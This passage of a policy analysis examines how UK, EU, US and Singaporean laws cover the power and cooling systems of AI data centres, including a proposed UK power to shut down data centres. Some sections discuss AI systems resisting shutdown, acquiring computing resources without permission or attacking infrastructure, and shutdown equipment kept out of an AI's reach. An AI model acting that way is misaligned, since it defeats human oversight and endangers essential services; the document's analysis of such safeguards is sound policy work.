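The coolant distribution units are the most likely to fall outside the rules. They belong to the tenant, so the developer can argue that its own service does not rely on them. If the tenant neither manages the data centre as a whole nor counts as a cloud provider, it has no duty either. Neither the Bill nor NIS2 would then make anyone legally responsible for the controllers closest to the chips. A regulator might reject the developer's argument and treat the building's cooling as a single system, but the developer would still need the tenant's permission to change the units.

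### Does government or classified work take a campus out of scope?

The exemption for secret and top secret material would rarely cover a whole campus. In the UK, it applies only to the extent that a company handles such material commercially on behalf of the British government, and only if the material is classified under British policy. An AI company that did secret work for the Pentagon at a British campus would apparently not qualify. Nor would one that trained a commercial model in Northumberland and later installed a copy on a classified network elsewhere, because the training involved no classified material.

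NIS2 excludes public bodies that work in national security or defence. A member state may also exempt particular companies from the security and reporting duties, but only for their work in those fields or for services they provide exclusively to those bodies. A campus with one defence contract and a hundred commercial customers would still be covered for its commercial work, and all its customers would normally share the same chilled water.

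American law works the other way round. Government customers add security requirements that a purely commercial campus doesn't have.

### Would anyone have to report a ruined training run?

Regulators wrote most of their incident tests for services that customers use continuously, but training a model works differently. Thousands of chips process parts of the same job in step, so a fault in one hall can stop all the others. Engineers limit the damage by saving the model's state at intervals and restarting from the last saved copy, so a power failure seldom destroys a run, but it wastes a great deal of computing time.

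A one-hour power cut at a 300 MW AI campus could cost the company roughly $3.2 million in lost computing time. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. A 300 MW campus with the same computing power per megawatt would have about 355,000. If restarting takes three more hours and the engineers last saved the model half an hour before the failure, the company loses four and a half hours of computing on each. The estimate assumes that an H100 equivalent is worth $2 an hour.

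An intruder could do more harm without switching anything off. Warming the coolant slightly, so that every chip ran 5% slower for 30 days, would cost about $26 million at the same price. The temperature might stay within the agreed range throughout, and the AI company might blame its own software for the slowdown.

Nobody would have to report either event at a training campus that NIS2 excludes. If the AI company counted as a cloud provider, it would have to apply the cloud tests, which depend on how many customers lose the service and for how long. A training run has no customers yet, so the test based on direct losses above €500,000 is more likely to be met. If accelerators cost €30,000 each, ruining 17 would be enough. It is less clear whether idle time counts as a direct loss when the company owns the chips and would have paid for them anyway.

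At the leased campus, one company can bear the loss while another has the duty to report. The developer must report a complete loss of power, even for a minute. But if a maintenance error makes two of twenty halls overheat for 40 minutes, the service is limited for less than an hour, so the availability tests do not apply. The tenant's work stops in all twenty halls, but the developer may lose only the compensation it owes under the lease. If the lease caps that at €200,000, the developer may have nothing to report, even if the tenant loses millions.

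The UK test depends less on customers. An incident can qualify if it has a significant impact on the information systems behind the data centre service, so tampering with a chiller controller could count even at a campus with no customers. Damaged accelerators could also count, because the government's factsheet includes any other significant impact in the UK, though an American owner could argue that a delayed model hurts its business in California instead. If ministers define "significant" mainly by the number of users affected, incidents at a training campus may not qualify, because it will usually have only one user.

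Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in September the government widened the range of data that companies must consider under the reporting test. This change might help if an attack corrupted a saved model, but it is not obviously relevant to a cracked cooling plate.

In the United States, CISA's 2024 proposal under CIRCIA would count a disruption to a company's own business operations as a reportable incident. A sabotaged training run would probably qualify if the final rule kept that wording. On this one point, the proposal is better suited to AI companies than NIS2 is.

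Leaving these losses out is defensible because the AI company bears most of them, and losing a few million dollars a day gives it a strong reason to look after the chillers. But the same controller may be running at twenty other campuses, whose operators would learn nothing from an incident that the owner kept to itself.

### The UK's AI Growth Zones

The British government wants the UK to have far more AI capacity than it does now. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that the UK will need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030 to protect the national interest, and warns against relying almost entirely on sites overseas. Clark and colleagues give 6 GW as the government's estimate for all data centres, not just AI ones. Meeting either estimate would require at least tripling the UK's present capacity.

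Much of the new capacity is meant for five AI Growth Zones, areas that can support data centres of more than 500 MW. Developers there get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. Being in a zone does not itself give an operator an enforceable duty to secure the cooling controls. Strengthening Britain's security is one of the Covenant's aims, but the Covenant is voluntary.

Any campus of the intended size would come under the Bill, probably long before it was finished. The £10 billion campus planned at Blyth in Northumberland could have up to ten data centres, and would probably count as a single site if one company ran it. Ofcom could be regulating campuses of several hundred megawatts within a few years of the Bill taking effect if developers build on schedule.

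### How much frontier capacity does each regime cover?

The UK Bill would cover only a small part of frontier AI capacity. All the UK's data centres together have 2 GW, about an eighth of the capacity at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, and much of that 2 GW runs ordinary business computing. If each of the five Growth Zones had a 500 MW campus, their combined 2.5 GW would be only slightly more than Epoch AI projects for Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site alone.

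NIS2's share is harder to quantify, but it is also small for the largest sites. None of the five biggest current campuses is in Europe, and neither is any of the five biggest that Epoch AI expects by 2028. NIS2 covers a European campus most clearly when a cloud provider or a developer runs it for others. It would formally reach much further if regulators treated model access as a cloud service and applied NIS2 to the American servers that provide it, but nobody has yet tested whether they could.

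Chinese and Malaysian sites are outside all three regimes. The Chinese sites appear to be much smaller by computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2. However, Epoch AI's data is incomplete, as it estimated in September that the 86 sites it then tracked had only 44% of the world's AI computing power.

Most of the largest campuses are in the United States, which imposes no general duty to secure their power and cooling controls. The five biggest together have about 4,400 MW. The reliability standards that NERC sent to FERC in November would probably apply to all five, given their size, but those standards are meant to keep the grid stable. The five largest campuses that Epoch AI projects for 2027 and 2028, all in the United States, would together have about 9,100 MW.

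## Do AI laws themselves cover the buildings?

AI laws cover the buildings only indirectly. The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to protect those models, mainly against theft and misuse. These laws matter to power and cooling mostly where an intruder could use that equipment to reach the servers, because a broken chiller doesn't help anyone steal or misuse a model. The UK has no comparable law, though peers and MPs tried in 2026 to add one to the UK Bill, with a power to order data centres to shut down.

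### Article 55 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

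The Act does not define "physical infrastructure". The term clearly covers the servers that hold the model, and read literally it could also cover the switchgear and chillers, because the servers can't run without them. But the Act's relevant recital points to a narrower meaning. The threats it lists are leaks, unauthorised releases, the circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), algorithms, servers and data sets. "Cyberattacks" could include an attack on a building management system (BMS), but the recital does not mention electricity or cooling.

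The narrower reading also fits the purpose of Article 55, which is to limit the harm a model could do to the public. For that purpose, a model that has stopped because its hall overheated is safer than one that is running. NIS2 is meant to keep services going, but Article 55 does not require a company to keep its model available, even if hospitals come to depend on it.

Article 55's one advantage over NIS2 is its geographical reach. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it, including in Tennessee or Texas. The duty falls on the model's provider, not on the owner of the data centre. At New Carlisle the provider is Anthropic, which would have to secure Amazon's building through its contract with Amazon.

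### What the Code of Practice makes of "physical infrastructure"

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns Article 55 into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. Most large American developers signed at least the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that its protection is adequate.

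The code repeats the Act's reference to physical infrastructure and ties the commitment to unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model, but not to sabotage of the power or cooling. Signatories must decide which attackers, including insiders, they intend to withstand, and adopt security measures to match. The measures in the code's appendix concern network access, malicious software, copies of the weights, staff vetting and testing by outsiders, and none requires a spare chiller or a tested generator.

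Some of the measures still affect the people and networks that run the plant. Signatories are to restrict physical access to the systems that hold unreleased weights, and to inspect the premises for unauthorised people and devices. A technician who services coolant distribution units beside the racks works within arm's reach of those systems, so the company would have to control the visit. If the BMS shares a network with the servers, a stolen BMS password could be a first step towards the weights. The company would have to close that route, which it could do by separating the two networks completely. That would make the weights safer, but the company could still leave the factory password on the chiller controller.

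An intruder could warm the coolant at a training campus for a month, as in the earlier example where the attack cost an AI company about $26 million, without anyone copying, releasing or gaining access to the model. In that case, the company has probably kept its commitment under the code. The company has probably broken that commitment if the intruder got in through a server that held the weights.

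The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, but the articles that give it these powers do not mention inspecting a data centre.

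The Act also classes AI software as high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure. A recital gives the example of fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Makers of such software will have to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from December 2027. Software that only adjusts the chillers to save energy would probably not count, because a safety component under the Act must protect people or property and not be needed for the system to run.

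### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer.

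SB 53's duty is narrower than the one in Article 55 because it does not mention physical infrastructure. The Act's incident reporting rules would not fill this gap. Developers must tell the state within 15 days about a "critical safety incident", such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model, if it leads to injury. The Act also covers catastrophic damage of more than $1 billion, but only where a model helps to cause it. If a saboteur burned down a training hall containing $2 billion of chips, the developer would have nothing to report under SB 53 unless its own model had caused the fire.

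New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for frontier models. A regulator might have been able to use the word "physical" to ask about the building, although the stated aim was again to prevent unauthorised access and misuse. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

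In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge many state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would pre-empt them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a pre-emption law by early December 2026, so SB 53 seems to remain in force. Trump also told the drafters to leave state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure" alone, apart from general reforms to permits. If Congress passed a law on those terms, states would lose some of their power over AI models but could still regulate data centre buildings.

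### Proposals to bring AI services into the UK Bill

Baroness Kidron's amendment would have added AI products and services to the digital services regulated by the Bill. This would have been the closest thing to a general AI law in the UK. Providers of regulated digital services must secure the systems their services rely on, so the amendment would have affected data centres' power and cooling systems. A chatbot company, for example, would have had to consider the cooling of the servers that run its chatbot, whether or not the chatbot counted as a cloud service.

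Kidron also proposed "red lines" for those AI services. According to UK Parliament's list of amendments of 21 August, a company would have had to show that its product could not cross them, and the AI Security Institute would have had to approve the product before anyone in the UK could use it. The red lines included resisting shutdown, acquiring computing resources without permission, and greatly speeding up attacks on critical infrastructure, including the systems of any operator of an essential service. A model that could break into a data centre's chiller controls would therefore have crossed that last line.

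Proving that a model cannot do something is much harder than proving that it can, because testers who fail to find a successful attack may only have failed to try the right method. A strict regulator could have used this amendment to keep most capable models out of the country. The government accepted neither proposal when the Lords examined the Bill in committee in September.

### A power to switch off data centres

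Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had meanwhile tabled a clause for the Commons report stage that would have let ministers order a data centre to shut down. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists 11 supporters, including Labour and Conservative members. The Commons passed the Bill without the clause, and Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then tabled a longer version in the Lords.

Under the Lords version, the Technology Secretary could have ordered the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important information system, and that this had created a catastrophic risk. Such risks would have included large-scale disruption to essential services and severe harm to human life. They would have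 had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving the order.

Even before any emergency, regulations under the clause would have required operators of data centres used for AI to install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide a secure channel for receiving it, and hold regular drills. An operator that failed to do so would have committed an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. After a shutdown, the operator could have restarted only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. These are the most specific duties about physical plant in any of the AI proposals, although they were meant to ensure that the plant could be shut down.

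In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Part 4 of the UK Bill lets ministers give directions to protect national security, which might already allow them to order a partial shutdown. But that power depends on a threat to the regulated organisation's own information systems. If an AI system running in a data centre that was working normally attacked the electricity grid, the threat would be to somebody else's systems. The last-resort power would have covered that case.

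The Lords version also contains a drafting slip, which parliamentary drafters could have corrected easily. It requires ministers using powers under "subsection (6)" to give operators written notice and tell them of their right to go to the High Court. In Sobel's version, that subsection contained the power to close premises and turn off systems. The Lords version put the criminal penalties there and moved the enforcement powers to subsection (7), but didn't update the reference. As written, the safeguards would have applied to the wrong subsection.

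### Why the off switch would need protection

Shutting down a large data centre takes more than cutting off its mains supply. The UPS batteries would take over at once and the generators would start, because the power chain is designed to keep the servers running. A shutdown system would also have to stop the generators and disconnect the batteries, or else open the breakers between the UPS and the racks. A large site may have hundreds of UPS modules, or a separate battery in every rack.

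Any system that can do all this on command is also a very good target. An attacker who got control of it could send one convincing order without understanding the chillers or the generator program. If every operator bought the same equipment to comply with the regulations, a single flaw might let someone switch off much of the UK's AI capacity at once. The grid would then suddenly lose a great deal of demand, as it did in Virginia in July 2026.

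A remote shutdown channel would also conflict with the NCSC's advice that outside software should read data from the plant but not control it, because a shutdown order has to travel from outside the site to its most important breakers. The clause did not require the order to act automatically, so an operator might have satisfied it with a dedicated telephone line, code words and an engineer who opens the breakers by hand. That would be slower but much harder to hack from abroad.

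The switch can fail by tripping without an order or by not tripping when ordered. Protecting against one failure can make the other more likely. Suppose a shutdown controller has a 1% chance of not responding to a real order and a 1% chance per year of getting stuck in a false "off" signal. The table shows what happens if an operator installs several controllers and their faults are independent.

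| Arrangement | Chance that a real order fails | Chance of a false shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 1% |
| Two, and either can shut down the site | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Two, and both must agree | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Three, and any two must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

The last arrangement is common in industrial safety systems for this reason. But the figures hold only if the controllers fail independently. At Google's UK site, the backup controller ran the same logic as the main one and made the same mistake. An attacker who stole a password shared by all three controllers would also defeat the voting.

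The clause was meant for emergencies in which an AI system may be the attacker. The shutdown equipment would therefore have to be inaccessible to that system, with separate accounts and no connection to the servers or to any software that the AI uses to adjust the cooling. Stopping the training job through the data centre's own management software would be quicker and put less stress on the hardware, but would fail if the AI had compromised that software.

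The UK Bill's ordinary security duty would probably cover false shutdowns but not a shutdown switch that fails to work. An operator must protect the systems its service relies on, and a controller that can cut off the power is plausibly one of them, since a false shutdown would interrupt the service. If the switch failed to work, the servers would keep running and the service would continue. Only regulations under the last-resort clause would have required anyone to test for that failure, through the drills.

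### Why the government refused

The Cabinet Office rejected the call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026), a Press Association report, quotes its view that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". This is correct as a description of where AI runs. The largest campuses are in the United States, and closing every data centre in the UK would not stop a model running in Memphis. Copies of a model with downloadable weights can run almost anywhere.

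In his explanatory statement, Sobel described the clause as a way for the government to intervene when AI in a data centre could cause large-scale harm. Its supporters never claimed that it would stop AI everywhere. The Lords version would have covered AI providers and the systems they offer to people in the UK, as well as buildings, so a minister could have ordered a company to stop serving British users from servers abroad. A foreign company might have ignored the order, but one with British customers and staff would have had reasons to comply.

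A stronger objection is that using the clause could cause the disruption to essential services that a minister wanted to prevent. The clause allowed the minister to shut down whole data centres, and a colocation building that hosts an AI system in one hall may host hospital records or payment systems in another. A power limited to particular halls or customers would have been easier to defend, and operators could have prepared for it in their drills.

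Critics outside Parliament argued that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology, Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Baroness Ludford had tabled an amendment that would have required a government strategy on that dependence within a year. The strategy would have done little in an emergency, but the dependence matters because a minister will hesitate to switch off a foreign AI service if British hospitals have no alternative.

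The government did not reject emergency controls in general. A week before the refusal, Howse reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. The NCSC's August 2026 guidance on AI agents, reported in CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, advises organisations that use them to keep an emergency shutdown so that they can "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. Stopping one piece of software is far less drastic than closing a building.

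The vendor measures of August 2026 might also let a minister have software disabled if an AI company supplied it to run a data centre's cooling. They would not let the minister switch off the operator's own data centre or its tenants' AI systems. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explains that the government adapted the measures from the powers it used to restrict Huawei equipment in 5G networks.

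### The government's own AI clause

A month after refusing the shutdown power, the government announced a different approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement on 12 October, the AI minister told MPs that ministers were considering how the Bill could deal with cyberattacks by AI and with loss of control. The examples were identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI risk across organisations, and investigating incidents so that others could avoid them. The government was also preparing a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The minister did not mention shutting down data centres.

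The amendment followed on 19 October, and accounts of it differ sharply. Telecompaper describes a measure to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation. The opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The accounts are compatible if the clause gives ministers a wide power that they intend to use narrowly. In that case, its real breadth will depend on the regulations.

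Smith's most important claim for data centres is that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could come within the Bill as a critical supplier. This is plausible for some developers even under the Bill's existing test, which covers direct suppliers whose failure could disrupt the country. A developer whose model adjusted the chillers at 40 British data centres through its own online service could meet that test, but one whose chatbot helped the same operators write emails almost certainly could not.

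Open-weight models are a harder case because a data centre operator can download one and run it on its own servers without signing a contract or telling the developer. It is doubtful whether the developer then supplies anything "directly" to the operator, and the service no longer relies on the developer's systems. Ministers would probably need to widen the wording of the existing test to include the developer.

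Designation could also bring a developer's own power and cooling into the regime. If the British chillers depended on a model that ran on servers in Texas, a power failure in Texas would be an incident affecting the developer's systems. Ofcom would then have a reason to ask how the developer protected those servers, or whether the British sites could manage without them. The sites' ability to manage without the servers would be easier to check and to enforce, because an operator can always set the chillers to a fixed temperature and disconnect the model. But the Bill leaves critical suppliers' security duties to later regulations, so the clause alone would not oblige the developer to do anything about its power and cooling.

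Smith also worries that regulation will make the UK lose access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no general AI law at the time, so other causes must explain at least part of its figure. But a developer that earned little from British data centres might well stop selling to them rather than accept inspections.

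She expected 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause, which was little time for a power that could reach companies worldwide. The government lost two votes on the Bill in the Lords that month. They concerned regular reviews of the legislation and a register of hostile foreign powers, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). Neither vote was about the AI clause, so it appears to have passed the Lords without a defeat. When the Commons considered the Lords' amendments in November, it had little reason to remove one that the government had proposed. The clause will not become law until the two Houses settle their remaining differences over the Bill.

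## Is there evidence that such duties work, and do other designs do better?

There is fair evidence that cybersecurity duties make organisations write policies, spend money and get their boards' attention. Nobody has shown that they make essential services fail less often, and no government appears to have measured their effect on power and cooling controls. Singapore and Australia have passed laws that are more explicit about some physical risks, but neither has results showing whether its approach works better.

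### What the UK learned from the NIS Regulations

The NIS Regulations took effect in May 2018, and the UK government has reviewed them twice. The first review, published in May 2020, concluded that organisations were beginning to improve their security but that it was too early to judge the long-term impact, according to the *Government response to the call for views on proposed legislation*.

For the UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022), officials invited all 605 regulated organisations to complete a voluntary survey, and 82 did. Of these, 68 were operators of essential services and 14 were digital service providers, such as cloud companies. None answered as a data centre operator, because data centres were not yet an essential service.

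Of the 68 operators, 28% said they had introduced new security policies or processes since the regulations began, and another 51% said they had strengthened existing ones. Cybersecurity also had more support from boards, according to 71% of operators. The digital providers reported fewer changes. Only 7% had introduced new policies and 36% had strengthened existing ones, while 43% said they already met the required standard.

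These figures probably overstate the regulations' effect. About 54 operators reported new or stronger policies, an eighth of the 436 then regulated, and those with progress to report may have been more willing to answer. The government also compared the operators with British businesses in general, only 33% of which had a formal cybersecurity policy. But 96% of the operators in the survey were large organisations, which are more likely to have such policies even without a law.

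About 85% of operators said they had made security improvements before the law required them in 2018, and regulators thought the work would have continued without the regulations, but more slowly. Nearly half of the operators said the threat of enforcement had not led them to improve anything, although there had been very little enforcement.

The costs differed a good deal from the government's forecast. The table gives average annual costs in 2016 prices.

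| | Forecast in 2018 | Estimate in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra security spending | £40.6 million | £101.1 million |
| Showing regulators that they comply | £237,000 | £1.16 million |
| Regulators' own costs | £4.1 million | £4.4 million |
| Reporting incidents | £73,000 | £986 |

Organisations spent about two and a half times as much on security as the government expected, but almost nothing on reporting, because they filed so few reports. The government had forecast 1,348 incidents a year, but regulators received only 13 reports in 2019 and 12 in 2020. The legal definition covered only a small share of the incidents that threatened essential services, and organisations told the NCSC about many more informally. Some may also have not reported incidents because they feared a fine.

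This makes the number of reports useless as a measure of success. A fall from 13 to 12 could mean better security, poorer detection or nothing at all, and nobody had collected comparable figures before 2018. The government accepts in the review that it can't tell whether the regulations reduced incidents. Its evidence that the regulations are working is organisations' own accounts of what they have done.

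There is even less evidence for power and cooling. About 83% of operators said they were putting more resources into physical security, but that could equally mean cameras or better-protected chiller controllers. Four months after the minister signed the review in March 2022, heat disabled both data centres at Guy's and St Thomas', a trust that the regulations already covered.

### What Europe's survey can show

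ENISA's *NIS Investments 2025* (2025) is a much larger survey, though of a newer EU law. It covers 1,080 professionals at organisations in critical sectors, 83% of them large enterprises. ComplexDiscovery reports that 70% of the organisations named compliance with rules such as NIS2 as a driver of their investment, which is decent evidence that regulation affects budgets.

The effect of this spending is less clear. According to MLex's *EU companies focusing cybersecurity spending on tech, agency says* (2025), organisations spent mainly on technology and outsourced services rather than staff, and late software updates, supply-chain risks and uneven preparedness persisted. More outsourcing has drawbacks as well as benefits for a cooling system, because each additional contractor may want a remote connection. Professional Security reports that NIS2 is prompting organisations to strengthen some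 of the most demanding areas of security, but that many find the directive hard to implement.

ENISA published the survey in December 2025, when several countries still had no national law to enforce NIS2, which also limits what it can show about enforceable duties. The threats respondents named were attacks, such as ransomware (55%) and phishing (35%), and the published findings do not separate building controls from other systems.

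For *Eight months of NIS2 implementation remains challenging for companies*, the German industry association eco surveyed 38 companies, which named documentation, the 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines, and risk analysis as their greatest difficulties. A sample this small, drawn from one association's network, can't represent a whole economy, but the answer is plausible because much of the early effort under a new security law goes into proving compliance to a regulator.

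### What the UK Bill would cost, and the 109 attacks

The impact assessment that UK Parliament published with the Bill in November 2025 estimates that 64 data centre operators will come into scope. It sometimes calls them 64 data centres, which must be wrong, since one operator, VIRTUS, has 11 live sites in the UK. The central estimate of the cost of including data centres is £149 million over ten years, with a range of £118 million to £214 million. According to UK Parliament, the department published another assessment in May 2026, so the totals may have changed.

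Most of the £149 million is for security staff and outside help, at about £190,000 a year for each operator, or £12 million a year for all 64. Each operator would also spend a one-off sum of about £114,000 on physical security. These averages come from the 2022 survey of hospitals, energy companies and other operators, so they don't account for the size of a data centre or the cost of its plant. The estimated costs are the same for a company with one 1.5 MW building as for a company with ten large sites, and a single large replacement chiller could use up the whole physical security budget.

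DSIT's stated method does not support its estimate of how many incidents data centres will report. The department assumes that each operator will report 16 a year, or 1,024 across 64 companies, but only 13 were reported in the whole country in 2019. It raised the figure to 16 from a baseline of seven for other newly regulated firms, which it says it calculated by dividing the existing number of incidents by the number of regulated organisations. Dividing 13 incidents by 605 organisations gives about 0.02. Data centres may still file hundreds of reports a year, because the Bill would make them report near misses.

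Each report is expected to cost £89, which covers less than two hours of staff time. Having someone available at weekends to meet the deadlines costs far more, about £9,000 a year for the average regulated firm.

DSIT could not put a value on the benefits, so it worked out how many attacks the Bill would have to prevent to pay for itself. It estimates that data centre operators and managed service providers together would spend £120 million a year on compliance. A serious attack costs a large firm in the information sector about £1.1 million, according to research by the consultancy KPMG, so the Bill would have to prevent 109 such attacks a year. There are 852 companies in the two groups, so about one in eight would have to avoid an attack each year that it would otherwise have suffered.

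On the same calculation, data centres' £12 million of annual security spending would break even if it prevented about 11 attacks a year, using KPMG's figure of £1.1 million per attack. With 64 operators, that is about one attack a year for every six. This seems a lot for an industry whose best-known recent failures were mostly accidents. But the KPMG figure covers only the victim's own losses, and a data centre's customers may lose far more. If each prevented failure saved the economy £12 million, preventing one a year would cover the spending.

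The calculation counts only attacks, but the assessment's example of why data centres need regulating is the heatwave failure at Guy's and St Thomas', which involved no attacker. If an operator prevented such a failure by moving its condensers, that would not count towards the 109. The break-even analysis therefore shows how effective the Bill would need to be against attacks, but cannot show how effective it will be.

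### The Regulatory Policy Committee's doubts

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which independently checks the government's impact assessments, examined an earlier draft. In *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025), published in July, it rated the assessment fit for purpose. It had failed the first version because officials had not justified rejecting other options. The rating covers the reasons for acting and the choice of options, but not the cost estimates.

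The committee asked for more detail on how DSIT had arrived at 64 hours for reading the rules, and questioned why the figure should be the same for every kind of newly regulated company. Its most serious criticism was that DSIT had promised to review the Bill's effects within five years without explaining how it would separate them from the effects of everything else that influences cybersecurity.

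It will be difficult to tell whether the duties reduce power and cooling failures, because such failures are rare. Suppose the Bill covers 200 sites and one in 20 has a serious failure each year, for a total of ten. If the duties halved that rate, the expected number would fall to five, but one year of data could not show this, because chance alone could easily produce six failures one year and 14 the next. Over five years, a fall in the total from 50 to 25 would be hard to attribute to chance.

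Even then, milder summers or newer equipment might explain it. Comparing sites just above the 1 MW threshold with those just below could help check this, but the smaller sites would have no duty to report, so Ofcom would have to ask them to volunteer figures.

### What operators told Parliament

Operators' main objection was to reporting. VIRTUS Data Centres told the Commons committee in February 2026 that a colocation company can't see into its tenants' computers, so it can't know whether a tenant has suffered an attack or how serious it was. If a tenant tells the company in confidence, a non-disclosure agreement usually stops it from passing the information on. If the tenant is also a regulated business, both might report the same incident, with the colocation company doing so without understanding it. VIRTUS asked for the Bill to exclude incidents that occur only in customers' systems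 and do not affect the data centre service.

It also listed the standards it already meets, including ISO 27001 and, for business continuity, ISO 22301, and asked regulators to accept them as evidence. Duplication is also a complaint in the EU. ComplexDiscovery notes that some data centre companies with financial customers must now comply with both NIS2 and the EU's separate law on digital resilience in finance, and that the overlap is sometimes hard to interpret.

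Bradley Thomas, an MP, raised the confidentiality problem with the minister, Kanishka Narayan, a few days before Parliament published VIRTUS's evidence. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the first notification requires much less than the full one, that the authorities need it to counter wider risks, and that he considered the requirement proportionate. He promised to monitor closely how it worked. His reply did not really address what an operator should do when its contract forbids disclosure, although such agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires.

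VIRTUS's objection is right about attacks that stay inside a tenant's servers, and the catch-all for "any other incidents" in the UK government's factsheet gives VIRTUS some reason to worry. A sentence in the secondary legislation could fix this. But the objection does not apply to the chillers, because the operator runs them and nobody else is better placed to report when they fail.

Other witnesses were more concerned about what the Bill leaves out. techUK (2026) complained that it relies heavily on secondary legislation to define its scope and what counts as proportionate. Companies can't budget for a duty whose details haven't been set, which is another reason to treat the £149 million figure cautiously.

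Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, asked whether Ofcom could cope, since regulators had told the committee they struggled to recruit cybersecurity staff. Narayan answered that the Bill would let regulators recover their costs and pointed to the government's training programmes. Money will help, but Ofcom will need some cybersecurity specialists who also know how a chiller plant restarts, and there are few of them.

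### Singapore's licences and the 2023 cooling failure

On 14 October 2023, during a planned upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore, a contractor wrongly sent a signal that closed the valves of the chilled water tanks. The halls overheated, and the banks DBS and Citibank lost many of their services until the next day. A minister later told Parliament that about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions had failed.

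DBS and Citibank both tried to switch to their backup sites, but a configuration error in DBS's network and a connection problem at Citibank prevented a full recovery. The financial regulator allows a bank's critical systems no more than four hours of unplanned downtime a year. It could act against the banks, and it barred DBS from new business ventures for six months after a series of disruptions that included this one. However, it did not license the company whose contractor had closed the valves.

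Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament passed on 7 October 2026 with the support of every MP who spoke, puts duties on the data centre operator too. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, explains that it creates two licences. Data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 10 MW must have a "foundational digital infrastructure" licence, as must cloud companies that average at least S$100 million a year in revenue from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 or so data centres exceed one of these thresholds.

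Holders of this licence must protect their services physically and against cyberattacks, have plans for business continuity and disaster recovery, and report certain incidents to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA can fine them up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

The law differs from the UK Bill mainly in treating resilience as a purpose in itself. Lee says it is meant to cover system misconfiguration, fire, flood and power cuts. A wrong signal to a valve is a misconfiguration in any ordinary sense, so an operator could not dismiss the 2023 failure as a maintenance problem outside the law. In the UK, a similar argument would depend on whether the event affected the security of an information system.

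However, Singapore has not yet settled the details, which IMDA will set out in subsidiary legislation and codes of practice. Lee's list does not include cooling. The voluntary guidelines for data centres that IMDA issued in February 2025 would be a natural starting point. MPs asked whether owners of older buildings would get help with upgrades and whether the rules might drive investment to neighbouring countries. Tan Kiat How, the minister of state who spoke for the Bill, replied that it gives businesses certainty about the framework and leaves the government free to adjust the requirements. British ministers have told operators much the same.

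The second licence covers energy efficiency at data centres with at least 3 MW of computing equipment. It will set limits on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. A data centre that draws 14 MW to run 10 MW of computers has a PUE of 1.4. To reach 1.3, it would have to cut cooling and electrical losses by 1 MW.

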